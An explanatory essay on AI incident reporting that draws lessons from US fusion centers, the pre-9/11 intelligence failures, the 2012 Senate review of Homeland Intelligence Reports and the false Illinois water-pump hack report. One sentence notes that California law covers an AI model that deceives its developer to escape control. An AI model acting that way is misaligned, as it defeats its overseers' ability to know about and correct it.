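# What fusion centers and other information-sharing networks teach about AI incident reporting

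## How incident reporting and decentralized intelligence sharing work

Incident reporting is the practice of telling a designated body that something has gone wrong, or nearly has, so that people can contain the harm, warn others or prevent a repeat. Pilots report near collisions, banks report suspicious transfers, and companies report intrusions into their computer networks. Intelligence sharing is similar, except that police officers, analysts and spies pass on signs of an attack that has not happened yet. In both, the person who notices something usually has only part of the information, and a stranger in another office has to judge how much it matters.

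Developers test AI models before release, but Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that many risks, including misuse, may become apparent only afterwards. Systems for reporting these problems are still new. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Anyone building such systems can study the fusion centers of the United States, a large and much-criticized network of state and local offices where police and other agencies pool information and pass it to federal agencies.

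### The warnings before September 11

On September 11, 2001, nineteen al Qaeda members hijacked four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. Parts of the US government already knew of a few of them. Eleanor Hill (2002), who directed the staff of the congressional inquiry into the attacks, described what they knew in *The Intelligence Community's Knowledge of the September 11 Hijackers*. In January 2000, the CIA was watching a meeting of suspected al Qaeda associates in Kuala Lumpur. Two of them, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, helped hijack the plane that struck the Pentagon 20 months later. CIA officers had al-Mihdhar's full name and passport number and knew that he held a US visa. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had information in its database linking al-Hazmi to Osama bin Laden's network but had not passed it on.

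In early March an overseas CIA station cabled headquarters that al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles on January 15. The cable was headed "Action Required: None, FYI." Nobody at headquarters put the two men on a watchlist or alerted the FBI. CIA employees later told Hill's investigators that their counterterrorism center had no formal system for watchlisting such people and too few staff for its workload. Several said they typically had no time to read cables sent only for information.

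So secrecy between agencies only partly explains the failure. Some of the information had reached other agencies, but nobody acted on it. *The FBI's Handling of the Phoenix Electronic Communication* (Hill, 2002) describes an even plainer case. By late August 2001, a single section of FBI headquarters had access to the facts about the hijackers, a warning from the bureau's Phoenix office, and the file on Zacarias Moussaoui, whose behavior had alarmed an instructor at a Minnesota flight school. No one there saw what the three might mean together.

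The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), a chapter of the official report on the attacks, lists ten missed opportunities from January 2000 to August 2001. All ten concern the CIA or the FBI, and none involves a local police officer withholding information. The commissioners compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests and prescribe drugs with no attending physician to coordinate them. They also doubted that watchlisting two of the hijackers would alone have stopped the attacks, since al Qaeda had adapted when other operatives failed to enter the country. Hill's staff found that before the attacks the agencies had no information linking 16 of the 19 hijackers to terrorism.

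In the chapter *How to Do It?* (2004), the 9/11 Commission said that the labels "information sharing" and "connecting the dots" described only symptoms. The underlying problem was that no one was firmly in charge of a case, with the power to draw intelligence from anywhere, assign work and track it. The commission still wanted agencies to share much more. Agencies released information only to people with a proven "need to know", a rule that works only if someone can say in advance who will need it. The commission wanted to replace it with a "need to share". It also noted that officials had already moved far in that direction, and by 2004 were circulating practically every reported threat, however dubious, and passing some as far as the president.

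### What "decentralized" means

The states, rather than the federal government, created fusion centers in this climate. The Congressional Research Service's January 2008 report to Congress, *Fusion Centers*, counted more than 40, most of them enlarged versions of intelligence units that state police forces had run for decades. The case for them was that more than 800,000 police officers know their own districts and may come across things that no federal agent would see. In Torrance, California, for example, police examined a phone dropped by a man robbing gas stations and uncovered a cell planning a series of attacks.

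The network now has 80 centers, according to the Brennan Center for Justice, a research and advocacy group at New York University. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) places its own intelligence officers in them. These officers work with local analysts to report raw information and write finished intelligence for federal readers, according to *Local Health Department and Fusion Center Collaboration for Advancing Health Security* (2026), which DHS wrote with NACCHO, an association of local health officials.

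In a decentralized network, many independent offices collect information according to their own priorities and send it to readers elsewhere. Those priorities change over time. Many of the earliest fusion centers dealt only with terrorism, but by 2008 fewer than 15% of the centers interviewed by the Congressional Research Service still described their mission that way. Local police forces worried more about gangs, drugs and street crime, and would not support a center that ignored them. One center added that a wider mission let it apply for more grants. Methods also vary. Harvard's Belfer Center noted that centers had guidelines but no standard procedures for collecting, analyzing or reporting information. Federal analysts therefore receive reports that other people selected for their own reasons and wrote up in different ways, and Senate investigators later judged many such reports useless.

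The 9/11 Commission had recommended a different kind of decentralized network, in which each agency would keep its own database and let the others search it. Agencies would first write every report in its most shareable form, with secret sources separated out, and would log every query for auditors. Above all, reports would meet the same quality standards whether they originated "in Pakistan or in Texas". Fusion centers had this independence but lacked most of the common rules. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, sees a similar weakness in American health care, where efforts to report AI incidents are fragmented and inconsistent because there is no federated framework, in which separate collectors follow shared rules.

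### Incidents, near misses and misuse reports

An *AI incident* is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. For example, a hospital's AI system suggests ten times the right dose of a drug, a nurse gives it, and the patient falls ill. If a pharmacist catches the error before the nurse gives the dose, the event is a *near miss*, which could have caused harm but did not. A *misuse report* is a report that a person is using an AI system, or another service, to do or plan harm. A chatbot company files one when, for example, it tells the police that its reviewers saw a user working out how to poison a named relative.

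People in the field disagree on where to draw these lines. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use. It finds that the volunteer-edited AI Incident Database counts events that nearly caused harm, while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, counts only harm that occurred. It also finds that legal definitions are narrower still and differ from one another. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses "incident" to cover both actual and possible harm.

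Counting incidents is harder still. If the dosing fault turns up in forty hospitals that run the same model, one database may record one incident and another may record forty. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count such cases as an open question. Until editors settle it, a rising total may reflect more harm from AI, more reporting, or just a change in the counting rule.

### The path of a report

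Whatever the field, a report goes through much the same stages, and it can fail at any of them.

Before anyone can report an incident, someone has to notice it. Automatic monitors help, but humans reported 38.3% of the incidents in one analysis of generative AI cloud services cited by Sidhu and colleagues. Monitors may catch a smaller share of incidents involving AI agents, which use tools and online services to carry out multi-step tasks. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that the companies monitoring these agents may never see their downstream effects.

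The person who noticed the event then compares it with the *reporting threshold*, the rule that says how serious, certain or urgent an event must be to report. Raising the threshold gives readers fewer reports to go through but misses more early signs. The next step is *filing*, and forms differ in how much they ask for at first. The European Commission's template, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, initially asks for little more than what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the root cause to a final report. The OECD and CSET want detailed categories of cause from the start. A reporter can fill in the short form within a day, when almost nobody knows the cause yet, but the long form is more useful for later analysis if people complete it.

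Staff at the receiving body *check* the report. They usually begin with triage, a quick sort by urgency and value, before trying to establish whether it is true. They also *remove duplicates*, since two reports of one event can be mistaken for two events or for independent confirmation of a single claim. Both jobs grow with the number of reports. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism chief before the September 11 attacks, told the 9/11 Commission that a warning of suicide hijackings would have been one speculative theory among tens of thousands of warnings, probably hundreds of thousands.

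*Sharing* determines who else learns of the event. The March 2000 cable reached CIA headquarters and at least one other overseas station. Staff at that station wrote the next day that they had read the news "with interest", but the 9/11 Commission found no evidence that anyone sent it to the FBI. *Storing* determines whether anyone can find the report later, and for how long. The NSA had material on al-Hazmi in a searchable database, but no one searched it. Investigators of an AI failure need logs of what users typed, but keeping those logs puts users' privacy at risk. Researchers have shown that attackers can recover sensitive details even from data whose owners replaced the names with codes.

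Last, the receiving body should *tell the reporter* what came of the report, which also provides a check on all the earlier stages. A CIA message from January 2000 stated that al-Mihdhar's travel documents, including his visa, had gone to the FBI. Nobody at the FBI remembered getting them, and when Hill testified, neither agency had found any record of the transfer. If the FBI had routinely acknowledged what it received, the CIA would have known at once whether the documents had arrived.

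### Learning, warning and holding to account

People report events for at least three reasons, each of which calls for a different system. To *learn* from failures, analysts want many candid reports, including minor ones, and can usually do without names. To *warn* others in time, people have to send reports before anyone has confirmed every detail. *Holding someone to account* requires names, evidence and a chance for the accused to answer, which take time and make people careful about what they admit.

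Incident reports serve several needs, and a single form sent to a single office will serve one of them well and the others badly. When a nurse gives a patient the wrong dose, partly because of a software fault, she will describe the mistake more freely if her report cannot end her career. Other hospitals that use the software need to hear about the fault the same day. The patient's family may want to know who was to blame.

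In January 2000, a CIA employee whose job was to repair communication with the FBI briefed two FBI agents on the Kuala Lumpur meeting. He wrote to a colleague that nothing so far "would indicate evidence of an impending attack or criminal enterprise", and that the CIA would bring in the FBI once something concrete pointed to a crime. That threshold was sensible for building a criminal case but far too high for issuing a warning, because a border officer needed only a name and a passport number to act on one.

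Designers of AI reporting systems have begun to distinguish between the purposes these systems serve. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), presented at a May 2026 workshop at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, separates three activities. Information sharing runs continuously and in all directions, for learning and prevention. Incident reporting goes one way, typically from a company to an authority, within a fixed time after the event, and serves oversight. Incident response happens in real time and aims to contain the damage. The NIST presentation warned against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a legal duty to report, which would give companies a reason to keep quiet. It also warned against assuming that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond.

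*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommends reporting by both developers and users, notes that some systems accept anonymous or confidential reports to encourage people to come forward. This helps learning but makes accountability harder, so a designer has to choose which matters more. Wei and Heim put the policy goal first among their seven features of a reporting system, but many existing schemes were set up without making that choice. Sidhu and colleagues attribute the mismatch between official AI report forms partly to a lack of agreement on what the reports are for, and add that collecting reports does not by itself produce learning.

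### How far fusion centers resemble AI reporting

AI incident reporting closely resembles intelligence sharing in several respects. Signs of an AI failure, like signs of a plot, are scattered among parties who do not normally talk to each other: the developer, the cloud provider, the business that built a product on the model, and the user who was harmed. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes failure modes and attack patterns that organizations now learn about in isolation and share inconsistently, if at all. The data are also sensitive in both fields. A useful AI report may contain private conversations, trade secrets, or instructions for repeating an attack.

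Both fields also look for rare, serious events among many harmless ones, so even accurate reviewers can produce mostly false alarms. If one of 10,000 reports concerns a real plot, reviewers who never miss a real plot and wrongly flag only 1% of the other reports will still flag about 100 harmless ones. Rarity also makes success hard to prove. The Congressional Research Service foresaw that fusion centers might be unable to show their usefulness if no further attacks occurred, and an AI incident office will face the same difficulty if it hears of no catastrophe.

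The likeness is limited because fusion centers report mostly on people, whereas AI incident reports mostly concern systems. Engineers can run a model again on the same input, read its logs and, if they find the fault, correct it for every user. Investigators can't replay a person's behavior in this way. A mistaken report about a person can also put someone innocent in a police file, whereas one about software wastes time and perhaps embarrasses a company. People also adapt to being watched. Hill's inquiry heard that al Qaeda may have picked the hijackers partly because they had no known ties to terrorist groups. Software faults seldom change to avoid detection, although California law already covers the case of a model that deceives its developer to escape control.

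Misuse reports concern people, so the fusion center is the closer model for them, and its hazards apply too. The September 11 hijackers opened 24 accounts at four US banks, and none of their transactions led a bank to file a suspicious activity report, according to an FBI account that the police news site Police1 summarized. In April 2001 an Oklahoma state trooper stopped Nawaf al-Hazmi, one of the hijackers, and wrote him a ticket, according to the newspaper story *Terrorist Ticketed Last April on I-40*. The CIA had known for 13 months that he was in the country. Stricter reporting by the trooper would have changed nothing, because the evidence that al-Hazmi was dangerous was in federal files that the trooper did not have. A reviewer at an AI company who reads a disturbing conversation is in much the same position. The reviewer can see what the user wrote but has little means of knowing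 whether the user is a novelist, a troubled teenager or someone the police are already looking for.

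## Fusion center reports examined by the US Senate

In October 2012 the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, a US Senate panel, published *Federal Support for and Involvement in State and Local Fusion Centers*. Its staff had examined for two years what the centers sent to Washington and what the federal government got for its money. Tom Coburn, an Oklahoma Republican, led the work, and Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat, also signed the report. The staff could not even determine how much the federal government had spent on the centers. DHS put the figure between $289 million and $1.4 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-terror data centers criticized* (2012).

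Senate investigators concluded that DHS officials at the centers had forwarded intelligence that was "oftentimes shoddy, rarely timely" and mostly unrelated to terrorism. They also examined why trained officials kept writing reports that their own colleagues discarded, and that part of their work applies well beyond policing.

### What the investigators read

Most of the evidence comes from *Homeland Intelligence Reports*. DHS officials stationed at fusion centers wrote these when local police or analysts found something federal agencies might want to know. The reports were short and raw, meaning no analyst had yet compared them with other information. Each draft went to reviewers at DHS headquarters, who could publish it to other federal agencies or cancel it.

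The Senate staff obtained all 610 drafts based on fusion center information from April 1, 2009 to April 30, 2010, so they could not be accused of selecting only the embarrassing ones. They saw even the cancelled drafts, with the reviewers' comments. The published reports alone would have given a much better impression of the system. The staff then interviewed current and former officials, surveyed fusion centers around the country, and read internal DHS documents, including performance reviews. They also examined some of the centers' own bulletins, such as a mistaken Illinois warning about hackers at a water utility.

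For a national intelligence network, 610 drafts in 13 months is a small number. That is about 11 a week nationwide, or less than one a month from each of the roughly 70 centers. Banks and online platforms send far more reports to the bodies that receive them. The delays described below occurred even though a small office could have read every draft.

### Cancelled and published drafts

Of the 610 drafts, 574 were unclassified, and the staff could trace what happened to each of those.

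| Drafts, April 2009 to April 2010 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified drafts | 574 | 94% of all 610 drafts |
| Cancelled | 188 | 33% of unclassified drafts |
| Published | 386 | 67% of unclassified drafts |
| Published, with any link to terrorism | 94 | 24% of published reports |

Headquarters cancelled 188 of the drafts its own people submitted, nearly a third. In their summary, the investigators counted these as a share of all 610 drafts (31%), but in the body of the report they counted them as a share of the 574 unclassified drafts (33%). The higher figure is better because the cancelled drafts were all unclassified.

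The 36 classified drafts could not have raised terrorism's share of the published reports by much. Even if DHS had published all 36 and every one had concerned terrorism, the share would have been 130 of 422, or 31%.

The staff counted generously to reach 94, including any report that related in some way to possible terrorist activity or to a known or suspected terrorist, whatever that person had been doing. Some of the 94 drew on old news stories or press releases, and 27 appeared to duplicate watchlist information that the FBI already shared by a faster route. Most of the published reports outside the 94 dealt with drugs, human smuggling and other ordinary crime.

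The 2007 law that implemented the 9/11 Commission's recommendations let fusion centers study "criminal or terrorist activity", as Lincoln Daily News (2012) pointed out, so a report on a drug route was within their remit. Such a report might have been useful to the drug squad in the next county, but the Senate staff assessed only its value to federal counterterrorism.

The Senate staff found nothing in 13 months of reporting that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped to disrupt an active plot. This is the most quoted finding, but it is weaker than it sounds because terrorist plots are rare. If a network uncovered one plot a year on average, it would still go 13 months without finding any about a third of the time. The staff could reasonably conclude that the centers were not uncovering plots every few weeks, but they could not tell from 13 months of reports whether the centers would occasionally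 uncover one or never would.

The reviewers' comments are better evidence, because a draft can be worthless whether or not there are terrorists in the area. One draft described two men in a bass boat on the Mexican border. Two state wildlife officers had noticed that the men avoided eye contact and that their boat sat low in the water. A DHS reviewer wrote that this might be a sign of something abnormal, "but does not reach the threshold of something we should be reporting". Another draft was about a foreign man who had tried to steal a pair of shoes. "I am actually stunned this report got as far as it did," a reviewer wrote. A third described a car model with folding rear seats, which let passengers reach the trunk without getting out, and suggested that people smugglers might find this useful.

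These reviewers worked for DHS and had no obvious reason to make the program look bad. One DHS official told the investigators that a lot of the reporting was "predominantly useless information".

Still, a reviewer can misjudge a raw report. The CIA cable of March 2000 about the hijacker Nawaf al-Hazmi also looked routine, and it mattered only because of information about him in other files. The draft on folding seats could not have become useful in this way, because it named no person and described no event. The bass boat report is harder to judge. The wildlife officers had passed on something odd, as the public is always told to do. If a second patrol had seen the same boat the next week, their note might have been worth having, though probably in a local police file rather than in a national intelligence report.

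### Why officials kept sending poor drafts

DHS gave these officials at most five days of training before they began reporting from the centers. In that time they had to learn what federal agencies already knew and what they still wanted to know. They also had to learn what the law allows a federal agency to record about an American who may have done nothing wrong, which is a difficult subject even for lawyers. DHS did not test them at the end, so headquarters could not tell who had understood the training until draft reports started to arrive.

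Once the officials were in place, DHS judged them by how many reports they filed and set quotas. An official who had seen nothing of interest that month could either miss the quota or report something trivial. When people report only what worries them, headquarters can infer from an office's silence that its district is quiet. A quota removes that signal, because headquarters then receives about the same number of reports from a quiet district as from a dangerous one.

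Officials faced no penalty for cancelled drafts, including the four who wrote 108 of the 188. Without those 108 drafts, the cancellation rate would have been 17% instead of 33%. One DHS official told the investigators that some colleagues' drafts made you scratch your head and ask, "what planet are you from?" The four may have been unusually careless, or they may have written a great deal, as the quota encouraged them to do. In either case, a manager would have found them quickly by sorting the cancellations by author.

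The headquarters reviewers were best placed to do this because they read everything, but they had no authority over many of the authors. They could cancel a draft and explain what was wrong with it, but they could not send its author back for training or lower that person's rating. Managers elsewhere made those decisions, and they did not have to read the drafts and could see that the author was meeting the quota.

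The managers' judgment of quality was sometimes unreliable too. One performance review singled out a report for praise that repeated that day's news. An official who read that review would have learned that speed and a prominent subject mattered more than giving federal agencies new information.

All of this could happen without bad faith. The writers did what their managers rewarded, and the reviewers did their job by catching the poor reports. But this took up the reviewers' time and delayed the good reports waiting behind them.

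### The four-office review

In 2009 DHS added another layer of review, mainly to protect privacy and civil liberties. Four offices had to clear each draft, and any one of them could cancel it by objecting. The review stopped most of the bad reports before they left the department, including drafts about constitutionally protected activities, but it also delayed the good ones by months.

A rule of this kind is stricter than it looks to the people applying it. Suppose each of four offices objects to one draft in ten, for unrelated reasons. Each office passes 90% of the drafts it sees, but only about 66% get past all four. In practice the offices would often object to the same drafts, so fewer would be blocked. The delay is harder to avoid, because a draft cannot go out until the slowest office finishes.

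The four offices also had more reason to avoid releasing a bad report than to avoid delaying a good one. A lawyer who approves a report on someone's lawful speech may see it on the front page of a newspaper. If the same lawyer leaves a sound report in the queue for months, few people will ever know, and the police officer who supplied the information will probably assume that federal officials were not interested.

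Most of the 94 terrorism-related reports reached readers months after DHS had received them, so even the accurate ones had mostly lost their value as warnings. A report that a suspected terrorist has just arrived in a city is useful for perhaps a few days, unlike an account of how smugglers hide drugs in a truck, which a trainer can still use six months later.

The investigators thought that DHS had introduced the review hastily and coordinated it badly. The dates support that criticism, but they also help the department's defense, because the 13 months of drafts date from when the review was new. An office that has just added four sets of readers will be slower than it will be two years later.

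DHS's more fundamental mistake was to add review instead of improving the drafts. The same few people kept submitting poor drafts under the same quota, and the department paid lawyers and privacy officials to filter them out. Better training would have both improved the drafts and shortened the queue, while additional review could improve only the published reports and made the queue longer.

### Successes that DHS claimed

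DHS had been telling Congress that the centers were working well. In a 2010 speech, Janet Napolitano, then the secretary of homeland security, credited a fusion center near Denver with "the key role" in bringing together the information on Najibullah Zazi, who drove from Colorado to New York in 2009 planning to blow himself up on the subway. The Senate staff found that the center had searched a few public databases and answered questions from the press, the Los Angeles Times reported. Colorado state troopers assigned to the center had done crucial work, but they were also assigned to help the FBI, and the staff concluded that they would have done the same work if the center had never existed. The staff made a similar judgment about the failed car bombing in Times Square in 2010.

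The staff applied a strict test. They gave a center credit only for a "clear and unique" contribution, not for help that another channel would have supplied anyway. A taxpayer deciding whether to fund the centers should apply the same test. But investigations usually have many contributors, and few offices of any kind could show that a case would have collapsed without them. The troopers' example also shows how hard the test is to apply, since the center's defenders could say that its purpose was to put state police and federal agents in regular contact.

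The department's own evaluations are harder to dismiss. The Washington Times (2012) reported that two internal government assessments had found weaknesses at most of the centers they examined. Neither found a center with all the basic capabilities it needed for counterterrorism. Coburn accused Napolitano of misleading Congress by praising the program while her department had these findings.

### The defenders' replies

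DHS called the report "out of date, inaccurate and misleading". Its spokesmen pointed out that the drafts were two to three years old and said that the department had found and fixed many of the problems before the Senate staff arrived. If so, the problems had been real. DHS had the files to count the drafts cancelled in 2011, and that count would have done much to show whether it had fixed the problems by 2012.

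The two sides also argued about access. In Government Executive's *Defenders of fusion centers hit back at Senate panel's criticisms* (2012), DHS spokesman Peter Boogaard said the committee had refused to look at relevant data, including important intelligence. Coburn told The Washington Times that DHS "threw up roadblocks in every area". DHS officials also said that the investigators had read copies edited to protect classified information and so could not judge how useful the intelligence was. That is a fair point about particular reports, but it does little to defend the 188 cancelled drafts, because DHS's own reviewers rejected them.

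Joe Lieberman, who chaired the full Senate committee to which the panel belonged, raised a better objection when he faulted the investigators for not reading the finished intelligence that analysts in Washington had written with the help of the centers' raw reports. A raw report that looks worthless may still supply one line of a valuable assessment. Testing this would require tracing the finished reports back to their sources, which the Senate staff had not done. Lieberman also credited the centers with hundreds of tips and leads behind FBI investigations then under way. Opening an investigation shows that an agent thought a lead worth checking, which is some evidence of the lead's quality, though weaker evidence than the investigation's outcome would be.

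Other defenders said that the staff had examined the wrong thing. Caryn Wagner, the DHS intelligence chief, said that daily contact between federal officials and local police mattered more than the written reports. Security Magazine's *Senate Report Investigates Costly DHS Fusion Centers* relayed a Fox News account in which DHS complained that the staff had concentrated on what the centers produced and ignored what local governments gained from working with federal intelligence officers. Wagner may well have been right, since two people who know each other can settle in a ten-minute phone call what took the four offices months. But conversations leave few records, so nobody could check how often they had helped or passed on a rumor. It is also hard to explain why DHS set quotas for written reports if the conversations mattered more.

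Eight associations of police chiefs, sheriffs and state officials said in a joint statement that the centers belonged to states and cities, which ran them for "all crimes", and that the investigators had misunderstood the federal role. Thomas O'Reilly, who until that April had run the Justice Department's national program for police suspicious activity reports, compared the centers with Interstate 95, which the federal government built from Maine to Florida knowing that local people would use it for short trips. He told Government Executive that the centers had helped produce about 25,000 fully vetted suspicious activity reports in the past year.

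O'Reilly's figure shows how much of the centers' work the Senate staff left out. In a single year, the centers helped produce about 40 times as many police suspicious activity reports as there were drafts in the Senate's whole collection. Different people wrote the suspicious activity reports under different rules, so the staff's findings on Homeland Intelligence Reports don't automatically apply to them. But the total of 25,000, like the DHS quotas, measures output rather than quality.

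The associations also accused the Senate staff of misrepresenting the 9/11 Commission's call for more sharing. But the commission wanted common quality standards too, and on standards the Senate staff were closer to the commission's position than the associations were.

Michael Downing, who led counterterrorism for the Los Angeles police, defended fusion centers to the Los Angeles Times. "There's a lot of white noise, but there are occasionally gold nuggets," he said. He mentioned a traffic stop in which an officer had seen extremist literature on the back seat, and a man who had walked into a youth meeting at an Islamic center and tried to recruit its members to kill. The fusion center that serves Southern California had shared both reports, which helped to start terrorism investigations. Downing did not know whether either had led to a conviction. The two reports differ greatly as evidence,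 because several people heard the man urge others to commit murder, whereas owning extremist literature is legal and gives an investigator little information.

Whether a few useful reports justify the many useless ones depends on how much effort it takes to sort them, and neither side had worked that out. A post on a national security blog, emptywheel's *The Senate Report on Fusion Center Fails to Ask or Answer the Most Basic Question* (2012), criticized the Senate's measure on other grounds. It summarized the panel as reasoning that the centers had failed because they had found no terrorists. By that measure, a center in a state without terrorists must fail however well it works, and a badly run center can pass by luck.

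The Senate study therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its headlines. Between 2009 and 2010, a high proportion of the material sent through one channel from the fusion centers to Washington was useless, and the rest arrived too slowly. The staff did not measure how much the centers helped local police solve robberies or find drug dealers, and they did not look for cases where someone at a center noticed a real danger but never reported it. They also had no comparable figure from an agency such as the FBI or the CIA, so the study does not show whether cancelling 33% of raw reports is unusually high.

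### Evidence since 2012

The House Homeland Security Committee published a more favorable study nine months later. In *McCaul, King Release Report on National Network of Fusion Centers* (2013), Michael McCaul, the committee's chairman, called the network "a vital part" of national counterterrorism but said it was not yet working at its full potential. The committee's majority staff spent 19 months on the review, visited 32 of the 78 centers, and received briefings from federal agencies and the centers' national association.

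The House investigation's method suited different questions from the Senate's. House staff recorded 147 hours of meetings on their visits, about four and a half hours per center. That is long enough to learn what the people there do all day, including the local work that the Senate left out, and what they need from Washington. Interviews are a poor way to find out how many of a center's reports are worthless, because few people volunteer that about their own office.

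The House staff were warmer in tone but criticized several of the same things. In their 25 recommendations, they asked DHS's intelligence office to address problems in how it approved analysts' work and in its programs for the intelligence officers and reports officers it sent to the centers. They also wanted performance measures to guide federal spending, which implies that the existing ones were inadequate. McCaul named the 2009 Fort Hood shootings and the April 2013 Boston Marathon bombing as painful examples of failures to share information. He added that the FBI was removing analysts and information-sharing tools from the centers. A network can fail to deliver information, which was the House committee's main concern, while also sending information it never should have, which was the Senate panel's.

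In 2010, before the Senate staff finished their work, GAO, the audit office of Congress, recommended that DHS set standard performance measures to show what results the centers achieved and commit to a date for completing them. DHS agreed. In July 2013 it began the *2013 Fusion Center Assessment*, a yearly exercise within a larger program meant to give "an objective basis" for demonstrating the centers' value. Such an assessment can show whether a center has a plan for handling tips and staff who know how to use it, but a center can have an excellent plan and still file useless reports, such as those about car seats. Measuring the reports themselves requires asking the people who receive them what they did with each one.

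The House Homeland Security Committee's staff report *Advancing the Homeland Security Information Sharing Environment* (2017) grouped its main recommendations under strategy, federal funding and resources, analysis, outreach and access to federal information. The staff had used nearly the same headings in 2013, although the network had matured in many ways by 2017.

Before a crowd attacked the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, the same DHS intelligence office had the opposite problem and reported too little. The department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, found in March 2022 that staff searching public websites and social media had seen threats concerning the coming events in Washington. The office emailed information to local partners several times but issued no intelligence report on the threats until after the attack. These employees were not stationed at fusion centers, so their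 record is not evidence about the centers' reports, but the causes are familiar. The inspector general found that many of the staff were inexperienced and inadequately trained. Some were also reluctant to report anything because the office had drawn heavy criticism for what it reported during the previous summer's protests.

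## Duplicate and unverified reports

In the Senate's sample, 27 reports appeared to duplicate FBI information. These reports described encounters between local police and people on the government's terrorism watchlist.

### One traffic stop, two reports

Suppose a police officer stops a car for speeding and runs the driver's name through the national police database. The name matches a watchlist entry, and she gets an on-screen request to call the Terrorist Screening Center, an office led by the FBI. Staff there check whether the driver is the person on the list or only shares his name. If he is the listed person, they pass on the details of the stop the same day. The Oklahoma trooper who ticketed Nawaf al-Hazmi in 2001 received no such request.

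The same stop can also produce a Homeland Intelligence Report. An official at the fusion center reads the officer's account, notices the watchlist match and drafts a report, which then waits for review at DHS headquarters. Federal readers receive it weeks or months after the stop, and it may add little to what the officer said on the phone.

The written report could still be useful if it added something, such as the passengers' names. But an analyst who finds one record from March and a late copy from June may conclude that the police stopped the man twice, unless both records give the date and place of the stop and someone compares them. Quotas probably encouraged these drafts, since a watchlist match was obviously connected to terrorism and the facts were already written down.

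### Overlapping offices

Fusion centers were one of five kinds of field office through which American police and federal agents shared intelligence. The others were the FBI's terrorism task forces, the FBI's own groups of intelligence analysts, regional centers that helped police with all kinds of crime, and support centers for drug investigations. The five kinds had 268 offices in total in January 2013. The Government Accountability Office's *Information Sharing* (2013) examined how much their work overlapped.

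The auditors asked managers at 37 offices in eight urban areas what they did, on which subjects and for whom. They counted an overlap whenever different kinds of office in one area did the same work on the same subject for similar customers. They found 91 overlaps in analysis, such as writing threat assessments, and 32 in support for investigations. Fusion centers were involved in 88 of the 91, and 54 overlaps included both a fusion center and the FBI's local analysts.

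These figures show where duplication could arise but don't measure how much there was. GAO counted activities rather than documents, so two offices that each wrote one terrorism bulletin a year would score the same as two that sent identical bulletins every morning. Fusion centers were also bound to score highly, because most covered all crimes and served federal, state and local readers.

GAO reported the views of officials at seven state and local police agencies that received the bulletins. Officials at all seven wanted all available information, but they disagreed about repetition. At three agencies, officials said that hearing similar things from several offices helped them confirm what they had heard. At the other four, officials called the repetition a burden. One of them had found ways to keep his email inbox from filling up, because a full inbox would reject new messages, including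 any that might be important.

Both groups could be right, depending on where the offices got their information. A second bulletin is valuable if the FBI and the fusion center each have an informant who describes the same plot, but it adds nothing if the fusion center has rewritten the FBI's bulletin. A police chief can't tell the difference unless the offices name their sources.

The regional centers and the drug program ran three separate systems to find overlaps between police operations. The systems warned units that were planning raids or undercover work near each other, so that officers would not mistake one another for criminals. A unit using one system could miss a raid entered in another. The drug program finished connecting the systems in May 2015. By October, according to GAO, police had entered more than 159,000 events and the connected systems had matched more than 800.

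### The Illinois water pump

In June 2011 Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped set up the control system for a small water district near Springfield, Illinois, was on vacation in Russia. Someone from the district called and asked him to check some data, and he logged on without mentioning where he was. Five months later a pump failed, and a repairman going through the logs found a connection from a Russian internet address under Mimlitz's name. The district told a state agency, and the state's fusion center became involved (Associated Press, 2011).

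On November 10 the fusion center issued a report titled "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion". It alleged that someone in Russia had broken into the control system and switched it on and off until the pump burned out. It also alleged that the intruder had stolen passwords from the system's vendor, which would have put other utilities at risk. Nobody had called Mimlitz, who told Zetter (2011) in *Comedy of Errors Led to False 'Water-Pump Hack' Report*, "I could have straightened it up with just one phone call."

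The story then spread by several routes. On November 15 the DHS intelligence office reported the attack as fact. The report's readers included Congress and the intelligence agencies, according to Zetter's (2012) account of the Senate investigation. Joe Weiss, a security consultant, wrote about the fusion center's report on his blog and gave the documents to reporters. Officials at the utility told local media there had been a cyberattack. By November 18, CNN, Wired and The Register had covered the story (Krebs on Security, 2011).

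That week, a state intelligence center, a federal intelligence office and the victim all described an attack, but all three accounts relied on the same login and the same guess about who had made it.

ICS-CERT, the DHS team that handled attacks on industrial control systems, was best able to check the claim. But it learned of the claim on November 16, six days after the fusion center's report and a day after DHS's intelligence office had passed it on. According to ICS-CERT's *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011), the team immediately contacted the fusion center and obtained a log file, which did not support the claim. At the utility's request, ICS-CERT then sent a team to interview staff, inspect the equipment and collect more logs. On November 23, it announced that it and the FBI had found no intrusion, no stolen passwords and no malicious traffic from Russia.

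The check took one week, while a call to Mimlitz would have taken ten minutes. The fusion center might have avoided the episode if it had called ICS-CERT before publishing, although a week's delay would have been harmful if the attack had been real.

DHS publicly blamed the Illinois report and the leak without mentioning that its own intelligence office had repeated the claim. ICS-CERT's bulletin corrected the news coverage, but a public bulletin may not reach everyone who read the earlier briefing, and only the office that sent the briefing knows who they are.

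Weiss had a reasonable excuse for believing the report. He told the Christian Science Monitor (*Illinois utility targeted by cybersaboteurs?*) that the report "never used one word to indicate it was preliminary or raw". A senior DHS official replied that this was normal. He said his department did not spend much time asking states to add caveats, because it wanted every suspicion reported and investigated, even if it proved wrong.

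The official was right to want early reports. But the fusion center could have reported early and accurately by writing only what people had seen: a pump had failed, the logs showed a login from Russia in June, and nobody had yet asked the account's owner about it. This would have taken no longer to write, and most readers would have known to call the owner.

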